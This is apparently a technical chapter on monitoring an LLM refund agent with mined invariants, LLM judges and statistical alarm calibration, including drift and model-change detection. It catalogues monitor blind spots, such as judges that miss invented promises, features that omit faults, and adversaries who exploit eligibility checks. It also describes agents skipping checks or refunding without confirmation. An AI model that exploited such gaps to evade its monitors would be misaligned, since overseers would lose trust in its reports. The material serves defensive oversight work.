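A probabilistic property states how often a condition holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the total probability of all traces that satisfy it. Dantas and colleagues recommend this form for agent safety rules, such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01".

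An operator can estimate such a probability by drawing prompts at random from the log, running the model on them and counting the responses that satisfy the condition. If 196 of 200 do, the estimate is 0.98. Its standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 200), or about 0.01, so the true value is probably between 0.96 and 1. To support a claim that the violation rate is less than 0.01, the operator needs 299 runs without a violation, because a model with a true rate of 1% would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

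These figures assume independent runs on varied prompts. Sampling one prompt 299 times gives a good estimate for that prompt alone. An average of 0.98 can mean that every prompt fails 2% of the time or that one prompt in 50 always fails, and an operator would fix these faults differently. Repeating each of many prompts several times separates the two cases. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) runs four trials per task on the τ-bench support tasks and reports both how often at least one trial succeeds and how often all four do. In the Kimi K2.5 results mentioned earlier, the success rate on retail tasks was 57.5%. If every task had been equally hard, all four trials would have succeeded on about 11% of tasks. They did so on 24.6%, so the model was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

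A monitor can't test a probabilistic property on a single run. It can compare the violation rate over the last few hundred runs with the expected rate, or predict how likely the current run is to stay safe. *ProbGuard* (2025) takes the second approach. It maps an agent's situation to one of a finite set of symbolic states and estimates from traces how often each state follows another. It raises an alert when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Users have to define the unsafe states themselves.

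The measured rate doesn't show what the rate should be. Suppose customers confirmed 98% of refunds, and 98% of replies were shorter than 150 words. A miner would report 0.98 for both. The unconfirmed refunds broke the policy, and the shop should enforce that rule on every run, but the longer replies were probably fine.

### Recording features instead

A feature is a value that software computes from the raw input or output, such as the length of a reply or the name of a tool. Daikon's *Front ends and instrumentation*, a chapter of the manual, points out that its data can come from any source, so an operator only needs a small program that computes the features and writes them in Daikon's format. Each feature discards most of the output:

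| Recorded feature | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | whether other software can read the output | whether the content is right |
| Length | cut-off and runaway replies | all of the content |
| Label | the decision | how close the decision was |
| Tool name | the kind of action | its arguments and result |
| Argument types | malformed calls | a wrong value of the right type |
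| Order of calls | skipped and premature steps | what the customer said in between |
| Yes-or-no judgment by another model | some of the meaning | repeatability and exactness |

Features also make the data discrete again. For example, "the reply is valid JSON" (a standard data format) has two possible values, and acceptable replies with different wording all get the value "yes". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) similarly defines the acceptable outcome in specifications for company agents as a class of valid resolutions, rather than a single string or a fixed sequence of calls.

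Someone has to design the features, and fully automatic alternatives have their own problems. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of miners that accept only true-or-false values usually either write the conditions by hand or split the data into individual bits, which makes the rules longer and can add spurious relationships. The paper's tool instead searches for functions that explain how the recorded values change.

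In one example, an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. From two successful and two failed traces, the tool inferred that the agent must never move up. An agent that followed this rule walked into a hole. After that failure and one more, the tool inferred the correct rule, that the agent's position must never equal a hole's position. This rule also works on new grids because it compares two recorded positions instead of naming particular squares. For the same reason, a shop should record both the amount refunded and the amount it authorised. A miner can then find that the two are equal, which it couldn't do with only a list of past refunds.

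An agent's final result is a poor substitute for a record of its steps. *CXBench* (2026) notes that a database can end in the correct state even though the agent violated a policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's confirmation. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and inserted faults into correct runs. When the agent skipped the eligibility check but refunded the correct amount, its reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the fault could be detected from a record of the tool calls but not from the reply.

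The opposite mistake is to record more about the order of steps than matters. Mohammadi's correct runs all follow one script, so a miner would report the script's exact sequence as an invariant. Mohammadi wrote such a rule by hand. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent called the wrong tool, and it raised no alarms on the scripted runs. But with a real language model at the same desk, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the desk's main checker had passed. A feature such as "the eligibility check came before the refund" records the order that matters and lets the rest vary.

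Daikon needs this kind of feature anyway, because its templates compare values at one program point and can't express "A happened before B" unless a variable records whether it did. They also handle text poorly. By default, Daikon reports a set of possible strings only if there are at most three, so it would report nothing about which of the refund desk's seven tools the agent uses. Miners that use a language model to propose candidates are less restricted. With Oca, the tool by Arvan and colleagues, 28% of the surviving rules called one of the project's own functions, which no Daikon template can do.

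The software that computes features can also have bugs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports a labelling program for τ-bench logs that matched each tool call to its result by ID. Most of the logs reused IDs, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. A feature such as "the refund succeeded" would have been wrong in those runs, and a miner could have missed a correct rule as a result.

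### Judgments by another model

Some conditions depend on meaning. A keyword search failed to recognise "sure, go ahead" as a confirmation, but a language model would probably recognise it. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a judge to check support agents for violations such as refunding more than the customer paid or opening an account when given only a name. Code can check the refund without a judge if both amounts are in the log. *CXBench* uses ordinary code to check the order of events and tool permissions, and a judge to check requirements about meaning. Code gives the same answer every time, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that its coded checks of tool calls were orders of magnitude faster than guards that use a model.

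When a judge fills in a feature, its mistakes look like the agent's behaviour. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the basic formula. Let θ be the true share of runs that satisfy a condition, q₁ the share of satisfying runs that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of violating runs that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

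Suppose customers confirm 99% of refunds, and the judge correctly labels 97% of the confirmations and 90% of the missing ones. In 10,000 refund conversations, it would flag 387 missing confirmations, of which 297 are false and 90 are real, and fail to flag another 10 real ones. A strict miner would discard the rule, and a monitor checking a handwritten version of the rule would raise mostly false alarms.

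With some hand-labelled runs, an operator can estimate q₀ and q₁ and solve for the true share, θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). In the example this gives back 0.99. But the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Fiedler measured a denominator of 0.094 for one judge on answers to biology questions, where an error of one percentage point in p moves the estimate by more than ten points. Even a good correction only corrects the overall rate and can't identify which 90 of the 387 alarms are real.

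Judges differ widely in these error rates. Mohammadi tested them on 100 correct refund runs:

- A model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged 33 as faulty.
- The same model flagged none when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.
- A model with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 with those instructions.

The last judge's verdict is always "faulty" in traces of correct runs, so Daikon would report that constant as an invariant. The monitor would then raise an alarm only when the judge approved a run, and it would miss nearly every faulty run because the judge flagged 99% of those too.

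Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's replies. The best judge in this test, the 14-billion-parameter one that checked each step, always flagged one of the promises but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases.

Asking the judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small model choosing the better of two answers was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% accurate with a majority of five. A judge can also apply a different standard from the operator's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two support agents whose τ-bench scores were nine points apart. One judge reversed their order because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores. Li also found that a judge's error rates depend on which agent it is judging, so an operator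 should remeasure them after changing the agent.

It helps to let the judge leave a question open. The checks in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* can return "indeterminate" as well as "pass" and "fail". A log can store an "indeterminate" result as a missing value, so the miner doesn't count an unclear conversation as a violation.

### Ten features for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent uses the tools and procedure of Mohammadi's desk. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and check eligibility. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount, and its reply may contain only what the tool results support. As before, the shop also requires the customer's confirmation and allows refunds to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The operator records the first seven features just before each refund call and the last three at the end of a conversation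 with a refund. The candidates below could all survive a few hundred runs:

| Recorded feature | Candidate invariant | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer verified earlier | always yes | intended behaviour |
| Result of the eligibility check | always "eligible" | intended behaviour |
| Refund amount and authorised amount | equal | intended behaviour |
| Days left in the return window | at least 0 | intended behaviour |
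| Destination and original payment method | equal | the sample only |
| Currency | always US dollars | the sample only |
| Sequence of tool calls so far | always the same four calls | the sample only |
| Refund amount and amount stated in the reply | equal | intended behaviour |
| Length of the reply | at most 140 words | the sample only |
| Judge's answer to "Did the customer confirm the refund first?" | always yes | intended behaviour, if the judge is right |

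The third column comes from reading the procedure. Nothing in the traces distinguishes the eligibility rule from the currency rule, and Daikon would print both in the same form.

By default, Daikon reports only limits between −1 and 2, so the way the operator records a value in the table can determine whether its limit appears. If the operator recorded the days since delivery, the rule would be "at most 30", which Daikon would omit. Recording the days left instead puts the limit at 0, which Daikon can report. The length limit of 140 would appear only if the operator widened the range.

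The destination rule is in the sample only because no customer in the traces chose a gift card. The first one who does will set off a false alarm. The operator could avoid this by recording a single yes-or-no feature, "the destination is the original payment method or a gift card on file". But that feature is already the shop's rule, written by hand, so mining would add only that the agent has obeyed it so far. Features that match the policy more closely produce better rules, but they also leave less for the miner to discover.

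The ten features miss some faults. If the agent promises free shipping on the next order, the amounts still match and the reply may still be short. If it refunds the same order in two separate conversations, each can look correct because every feature describes a single conversation. If it wrongly refuses a refund, it never reaches either recording point. To address the last two faults, the operator could add a count of earlier refunds for the order and record every conversation at its end, including those without a refund. Invented promises are harder to detect because they can take any form, and the judge would be a weak safeguard, since it missed nearly all of three such promises.

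## The statistics of spurious invariants and false alarms

Four of the ten candidates in the refund table are true only of the sample, so a monitor that enforced them would eventually raise a false alarm. An operator can calculate how soon if the runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, meaning that one conversation doesn't affect the next and that the customers, the shop and the model stay the same. Real systems break this assumption, for example when a shop starts selling abroad, so the figures below apply only while it holds.

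### What survival proves

Take one rule that someone chose before looking at the traces, such as "the refund equals the authorised amount". Let p be its violation rate, the share of all runs that break it. The probability that n fresh runs all satisfy the rule is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 fresh runs without a violation, the operator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

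A candidate invariant that holds on every test run may still fail on later ones. *Data-Driven Template-Free Invariant Generation* (2023) describes a tool that tests its final candidates on more than 72 further runs, and concludes that each is likely to be valid at the 0.95 level. But 72 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 4%. That rate may be acceptable for a hint to a programmer, but a monitor that used such an invariant could raise an alarm on one run in 25.

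The binomial distribution extends the calculation to rules with a few violations. One violation in 3,000 fresh runs puts the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.16%, and two put it at 0.21%. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses this method to check sets of states that a system should not leave. The guarantee holds only if the candidate was chosen independently of the samples used to test it.

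### Choosing from a million candidates

A miner doesn't choose its rules in advance. It tries m candidates and keeps the ones that survive, so some survivors were just lucky. A standard result in learning theory allows for this. Lecture notes from Princeton University and the University of Washington derive it in a few steps:

1. Call a candidate bad if its violation rate is above ε.
2. A bad candidate survives n runs with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
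3. There are at most m bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most m × e^(−εn).
4. Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives ε = (ln m + ln(1/δ))/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate then has a violation rate of at most ε. For a million candidates, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0)/10,000, or 0.17%. For a single rule chosen in advance, it would be 0.03%. The bound grows with the logarithm of m, so searching a thousand times more candidates raises it only to 0.24%.

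The bound can vary by candidate. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) proves a version in which each candidate has a weight, the weights sum to at most 1, and ln(1/weight) replaces ln m. A shop could give "the refund equals the authorised amount" a weight of 1%, which lowers that candidate's bound to 0.08%. The shop has to set the weights before it sees the traces, and the candidates it considers unlikely get worse bounds.

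But these bounds apply to each invariant separately, while a monitor raises an alarm when any invariant fails. Suppose 3,000 invariants survive, each with a violation rate of 0.17%. If they all fail on the same runs, the monitor's alarm rate is also 0.17%. But fewer than 600 of them could cause an alarm on every run if no two failed on the same run.

The theorem doesn't give a useful bound for the whole set. A million candidates form 2^1,000,000 possible sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,000. With 10,000 runs, the bound on the set's alarm rate would be about 69, but a rate can't exceed 1. The mining traces therefore give no guarantee for the monitor as a whole.

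*Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) ran several miners on the same log and found a mined specification that fell below the user's threshold as a whole, even though each of its rules met the threshold.

### Ranges that fit too closely

Ranges show how large the combined rate can be. Suppose a miner records the smallest and largest of n values and reports them as limits. Now add the value from the next run. If all n + 1 values come from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest and equally likely to be the largest. The new value is therefore outside the old range with probability

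2/(n + 1)

For n = 1,000 this is 0.2%. A monitor with 200 independent ranges then raises an alarm on a normal run with probability 1 − (1 − 2/1,001)^200, or 33%, even though every range accurately describes the traces it was mined from. Reducing the monitor's false alarm rate to 1% would take about 40,000 mining runs.

Logged columns are rarely independent. If one unusual conversation breaks many ranges at once, the alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. Repeated values also reduce alarms, because a new value equal to the old maximum is still within the range.

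The rule of three gives too low a limit on the violation rate here because the miner fitted each range as tightly as the data allowed. For a range with two fitted ends, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

### Separate traces for mining, filtering and calibration

The remedy is to use fresh traces for each decision. The operator divides the recorded conversations into three groups at random, keeping each conversation whole:

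1. **Mine** candidate invariants on one group.
2. **Filter** them on another group, and drop or correct those that acceptable runs violate.
3. **Calibrate** on the last group. Freeze the set of invariants, run it as a single detector, and count the runs that raise at least one alarm.

If 3,000 calibration runs raise no alarm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the alarm rate of the whole set of invariants. The bound doesn't depend on how many invariants there are or how much they overlap, because each run gives one yes-or-no result.

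Filtering can remove most of the mined rules. Suppose the operator takes the 200 ranges mined from 1,000 runs and filters them using another 1,000. A range survives only if the smallest and largest of all 2,000 values both come from the mining group, which has a probability of about one in four. About 50 ranges remain, and the alarm rate falls from 33% to 5%. If the operator instead widens every range to cover all 2,000 runs, all 200 remain, but the alarm rate falls only to 18%.

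With 9,000 filter runs, only about two of the 200 ranges would survive unchanged. But a rule that reflects a real limit, such as "days left in the return window is at least 0", will survive any number of filter runs as long as the agent follows the policy.

The operator can use the calibration traces only once. Suppose the monitor raises four alarms on them, and the operator deletes the rules responsible and tests the rest on the same traces. The second test will raise no alarms, but those traces have served as filter traces and can't support the 0.1% limit. The operator can accept the measured rate or collect new runs. The operator can also prepare ten versions of the monitor beforehand and test them all on the same 3,000 runs. The selection bound with m = 10 then gives a limit of 0.18% for any version that raises no alarm.

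### Coincidences and shuffled traces

Splitting the traces shows how often a rule fails, but not whether the relationship it describes is real. Daikon tests whether a relationship could be a coincidence, but it uses the same probability limit for ten candidates as for a million. The Bonferroni correction divides this limit by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive below the original limit. With a million candidates and a limit of 0.01, the limit for each test becomes one in 100 million. In the earlier example with 100 possible values, "x is not 0" then needs 1,833 samples instead of 459.

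*Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) compares three corrections for rules mined from tables: adjusting the significance threshold directly, testing rules on held-out data, and permutation, which shuffles the data to measure how strong a rule can look by chance. Mining without a correction produced many spurious rules. All three methods controlled the false positives, and permutation detected the most real rules but needed a lot of computing time.

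A shop can apply the same idea to its refund table by shuffling each column separately, which keeps each column's values but breaks the connections between columns. The rule "the refund equals the authorised amount" will fail on most shuffled rows. The rule "days since delivery is less than the amount in dollars" will hold about as often as before, because almost any return time is smaller than almost any price. The operator can therefore drop this second rule. But shuffling can't test a rule about one column, such as "the currency is US dollars".

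Rules about time need a different shuffle. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of the form "an event A occurs within four seconds before every event B". A rule's score is its coverage, the share of B events with a matching A in the window. In a busy trace, coverage can be high just because every window contains many events. The paper's test therefore keeps the timestamps in place, shuffles the complete event records among them, and subtracts the average shuffled coverage from the original coverage. A result near zero means the order of events added little to the score.

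Sinha, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) introduced this check for records of internet packets in *Explainable Rule Mining of IPv6 Extension-Header Presence Patterns from Paired-Vantage Captures*. They first tried it on an artificial trace in which a marker always caused an event two packets later. Shuffling reduced the rule's score from 99.99% to 59.0%, so the check detected a real temporal rule.

In the real packets, the main mined rule linked payload size to a fragment header, which marks a piece of a larger packet. Shuffling whole packets did not lower the rule's score. Shuffling the columns separately reduced the share of medium-sized or larger packets with a fragment header from 81% to 20%, which is the share among all packets. The connection was real but involved two properties of the same packet, so a monitor could check it without remembering earlier packets.

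A shuffle result near zero is not enough reason to remove a rule's time window, however. Kekatos and colleagues found a rule with 99% coverage whose score barely changed after shuffling, but coverage dropped by 78 percentage points when they required both conditions to hold in the same event. The rule needed the window, but the window held so many candidate events that almost any order gave a match. They therefore decide whether a monitor needs the window by comparing the rule with its same-event version rather than by shuffling.

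A temporal rule can pass the shuffle test and still not belong in the specification. In the packet data, the temporal rules that depended on order reflected the schedule on which researchers sent the test packets. Mohammadi's refund runs all followed one script, so the exact sequence of calls would pass easily even though other sequences are acceptable. The test can also fail to support a rule that the shop needs. If an agent rereads the returns policy every few calls, shuffling will hardly change how often "the agent read the policy shortly before the refund" holds, but the shop may still require it.

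Faulty timestamps also create coincidences. The 21 receivers in the packet data all started their clocks at zero. When Kekatos and colleagues put the traces on one time axis without correcting for this, the coverage of one rule rose from 11.6% to 91.6%, because events on different continents appeared to follow each other. They also shifted timestamps at random by up to 120 seconds in a thinned set of labelled industrial network traffic, which raised one rule's false alarms by 34% and changed its correct detections by less than 0.03%. An operator who merges agent logs from several servers should align the clocks before mining.

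### Calibrating a violation score

So far the monitor has raised an alarm whenever any invariant failed. It can instead give each run a violation score, such as the number of invariants the run violates, and raise an alarm only when the score is unusually high. Conformal calibration sets the threshold by comparing each new run with n acceptable runs that the operator kept out of mining and filtering. The monitor computes a p-value for the new run:

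p = (1 + number of calibration runs with at least the same score) / (n + 1)

It raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false alarm rate that the operator is willing to accept.

Suppose that of 999 calibration runs, 940 violate no invariant, 50 violate one, 8 violate two, and 1 violates four. A new run that violates three gets p = (1 + 1)/1,000 = 0.002. It raises an alarm if α is 1% but not if α is 0.1%. A run that violates five gets p = 0.001 and raises an alarm at either level.

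The guarantee follows from the same symmetry as the range formula. Suppose the new run is acceptable and exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that reordering all the runs would not change their joint probability. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank, so the probability that p is at most α is at most α. Ties between scores can only make alarms rarer.

This guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, though a random score would catch faults no more often than it flagged acceptable runs. As Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, while the quality of the score determines how many anomalies the detector finds.

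Because p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration runs. With fewer, the monitor would never raise an alarm. Even 999 runs achieve 0.1% only on average over many calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual rate for a particular set. With 999 runs and α = 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that the actual rate is above 0.3%. This is the rule of three again, so 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Bates and colleagues find that even with 1,600 calibration runs and a target of 1%, an actual rate above 1.5% is quite possible.

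Adjusted p-values can stay valid at every threshold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes alarms harder to raise. With 1,000 calibration runs, it increases the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so using a threshold of 0.001 would require about 4,600 runs.

### Alarms over many runs

A limit on each run's false alarm rate doesn't limit the total. At 0.1%, a monitor raises about ten false alarms in 10,000 acceptable runs. Statisticians have several methods for many tests at once, and they control different errors:

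| Method | Error it controls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold α | chance that one acceptable run raises an alarm | false alarms grow with the number of runs |
| Bonferroni | chance of any false alarm in a batch | catches few faults in large batches |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | expected share of false alarms among a batch's alarms | has to wait for the whole batch |
| Online rules | the same share, for runs that arrive one by one | thresholds shrink when faults are rare |
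| Online rules with fading memory | the same share, with recent alarms counting most | no limit on the share over the whole history |

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling it. Their procedure sorts the p-values of N runs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N, and flags the first k runs.

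For example, let N be 1,000 and α be 10%, and let the four smallest p-values be 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0009. Their limits are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004. If no later p-value meets its limit, the procedure flags three runs. Bonferroni applies the strictest limit, 0.0001, to every run and flags only two.

The p-values in a batch all depend on the same calibration runs, and many statistical methods fail when p-values are dependent. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this the main challenge in controlling the false discovery rate with these p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls that rate, again on average over calibration sets. But the dependence breaks Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly. With three times as many new runs as calibration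 runs, its false alarm rate was 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

A controlled false discovery rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor finds anything, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies it. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, calculate how many calibration runs the procedure needs. With n calibration runs, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so if the procedure flags any runs in a batch of N, it must flag at least N/(α(n + 1)), where α is the target false discovery rate. With 1,000 calibration runs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, the minimum is ten. If the batch contains ten faults that all score higher than every acceptable run, the procedure finds all ten. If it contains only five, the chance of finding them is 3.1%, however good the score is. At the same α, the procedure would need about 100,000 calibration runs to flag a single fault alone in a daily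 batch of 10,000 runs.

A monitor that blocks refunds can't wait until the end of the day to decide, so it needs an online rule, which sets a significance threshold for each run as it arrives. Under many of these rules, each test lowers the thresholds available to later tests, and each alarm raises them again. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, point out that these rules work poorly when faults are rare. During a long period without alarms, the thresholds fall almost to zero, and the monitor then misses even obvious faults. Their version gradually gives old decisions less weight, which keeps the threshold above a fixed minimum.

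Ordinary conformal p-values do not meet the requirements of these online rules either. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) solves this by updating the calibration set as new data arrive. To do this for a refund agent, someone would have to keep judging which new runs were acceptable.

### When faults are rare

Suppose a monitor checks a million runs a day, and one run in 10,000 is faulty. It detects 80% of faults and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

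- Of the 100 faulty runs, 80 raise an alarm and 20 do not.
- Of the 999,900 acceptable runs, about 1,000 raise an alarm.

Only 7% of the alarms are real. At three minutes per alarm, a person would need 54 hours to review the day's alarms. A team with 1,000 runs a day would get about one false alarm a day, which is easy to review, but it would still get more than 12 false alarms for each real one.

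Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In the paper's example, a small site produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to them any more.

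Better detection can't solve this problem. Even if the refund monitor caught all 100 faults, only 9% of its alarms would be real, up from 7%. For half of the alarms to be real at 80% detection, the false alarm rate has to fall to 0.008%. Confirming that rate with the rule of three takes about 37,500 fresh runs without a false alarm.

### The price in missed faults

An operator can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this also hides faults. Rebjock and colleagues illustrate their methods with scores that follow a bell curve around 0 for normal observations and around 3 for anomalies, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a million runs with 100 faults, these curves give the following results:

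| False alarm rate | False alarms | Faults caught | Faults missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 75 | 25 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 54 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 24 | 76 | 19% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 50% |

With this score, the operator must miss 90% of the faults for half the alarms to be real. A score that better separates faults from normal behavior would miss fewer, but the operator can't know how well a score separates them without examples of faults.

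Raising the threshold for every invariant often loses detections unnecessarily, because some invariants cause most of the false alarms. Suppose that in the monitor with 1,000 false alarms and 80 detected faults, the limit on reply length causes 600 of the false alarms and catches no fault that other rules miss. Deleting it would remove those false alarms without losing any detections. The rule that refunds go to the original payment method causes another 300, all for customers who chose a gift card on file, but it also catches ten faults that no other rule does. Deleting this rule too would leave 100 false alarms and 70 detected faults. Adding a precondition that excludes valid gift cards would also leave 100 false alarms, but could keep all 80 detections. SPADE, a tool for language model pipelines, also accounts for both false alarms and missed faults when it selects assertions.

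This kind of comparison requires faulty runs. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, finding 100 faulty runs takes about a million labelled runs, and an estimated detection rate of 80% would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Inserting artificial faults, as Mohammadi did, takes much less work, but the results apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert.

Strict mining also loses a correct rule whenever a faulty run in the traces violates it. If one run in 10,000 has such a fault, the probability of at least one faulty run is about 10% in 1,000 runs and 63% in 10,000. Mining more runs reduces false alarms but makes this loss more likely. If only one or two runs violate a candidate rule, someone should read those runs before an operator drops it, and keep the rule if the runs were faulty.

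## What happens when inputs or models change

The guarantees from the rule of three and conformal calibration depend on the next run being interchangeable with the recorded ones. If a shop starts selling gift cards in December, its December conversations differ systematically from those in October, and neither guarantee covers them.

If a share d of new runs is of a new kind and the rest resemble the calibration runs, a monitor calibrated to a false alarm rate of α has an actual rate of at most (1 − d)α + d. With α = 0.1% and d = 5%, the bound is about 5.1%. More calibration runs from October wouldn't lower it, because they don't include the new kinds of requests that customers will make in December.

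### Four causes of a rise in violations

Researchers use the term distribution shift for a change, after the traces were collected, in the inputs a system receives or in how outputs depend on them. Four different causes can make violations rise, and an operator should respond differently to each. The examples in the middle column all break the mined rule "the refund goes to the original payment method":

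| Cause | A refund that breaks the rule | Harm that breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| New but legitimate inputs | Many customers ask for refunds to gift cards that they received in December and put on file | Customers start writing in Spanish, and the agent more often returns the wrong one of two tablets, at that tablet's correct price |
| Changed relation between inputs and right answers | The shop now refunds clearance items only to gift cards, and the agent follows the new policy | A recall entitles customers to late refunds, but the agent still turns them away |
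| Changed model or serving stack | An updated model chooses the gift card when the customer names no destination | An updated model promises free shipping in its replies |
| Inputs chosen by an adversary | A thief takes over an account, adds a gift card and requests a refund to it | A fraud ring learns which false damage claims the eligibility check accepts |

In each middle example, the log shows a Mastercard as the original payment method and a gift card as the destination, so the monitor raises the same alarm for a proper clearance refund and for a theft. The actions in the examples on the right harm the shop or its customers, but the violation count doesn't rise.

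Adversaries also make past frequencies nearly useless. A fault that occurs in one out of 100,000 ordinary conversations can occur in every conversation with someone who knows how to cause it.

### Replaying fixed inputs

An operator can distinguish a changed model from other causes by replaying a saved set of probe inputs every day and counting the violations. The inputs stay the same, so a lasting rise beyond chance points to the model or its serving stack, which includes the system prompt, the number format and the software that runs the model.

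For a refund agent, everything around the model has to stay fixed too. If the replay uses today's date, the number of days left in the return window shrinks until a rule fails, even though the model hasn't changed. It is easiest to save real conversations up to just before the refund call, along with the tool results and policy text, and have the model produce only the next step.

Since the model samples its replies, each probe needs several repetitions. Running 50 probes 20 times each gives 1,000 runs per replay. If 10 runs broke a rule last month and 30 do now, a difference that large would occur about 0.2% of the time if nothing had changed. Repeating prompts works well here because the replay only tests whether the model behaves differently on these prompts, though it was a poor way to estimate the violation rate across all customers.

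Providers may change a model for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Its method searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so even a tiny change in the model can alter the output dramatically. The method needs only the output tokens, and the paper demonstrates it on 131 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same prompts for every model, so an operator doesn't have to search for new ones after each change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses token probabilities rather than text, and its hourly probes of 189 endpoints revealed 37 suspected changes in just over four months.

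These general probes show that something changed, but not whether the change matters for refunds. Border inputs may also react to harmless numerical noise, because a different batch size can alter the chosen token when two tokens are nearly tied. An operator can use the probes as an early sign of change and use saved refund conversations to check whether the rules still hold.

If violations rise among live runs but not among the probes, the likely causes are new inputs, a change in what counts as a right answer, or an adversary, and someone has to read the violating runs to tell which. The probes can also miss a model change. If all 50 probes are in English, an update that harms only Spanish conversations will look like a change in what customers send. The operator should add recent conversations to the probe set from time to time and keep the old probes for comparison.

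### Testing after every run

The operator also has to decide whether a rise in live violations is more than chance. Suppose the shop compares each day's runs with the calibration runs at a significance level of 1%. Even if nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year of daily tests is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) criticises standard drift detectors on these grounds. One of them, ADWIN, limits false alarms within a single window of data, but the number of windows keeps growing.

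Sequential tests let the operator check the result after every run. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes its test as a game in which a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against exchangeability. The software compares each run with all earlier runs to compute a conformal p-value, breaking ties at random. If the runs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

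A gambler who expects unusually high violation scores bets on small p-values. One of the bets in the paper multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p after each run:

| Run | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.06 |

If every later p-value were 0.05, the capital would pass 100 at run 15. Without a change, the factor averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain from any run, whatever happened before. A process with this property is a martingale, and this one is a conformal test martingale. Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck:

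P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

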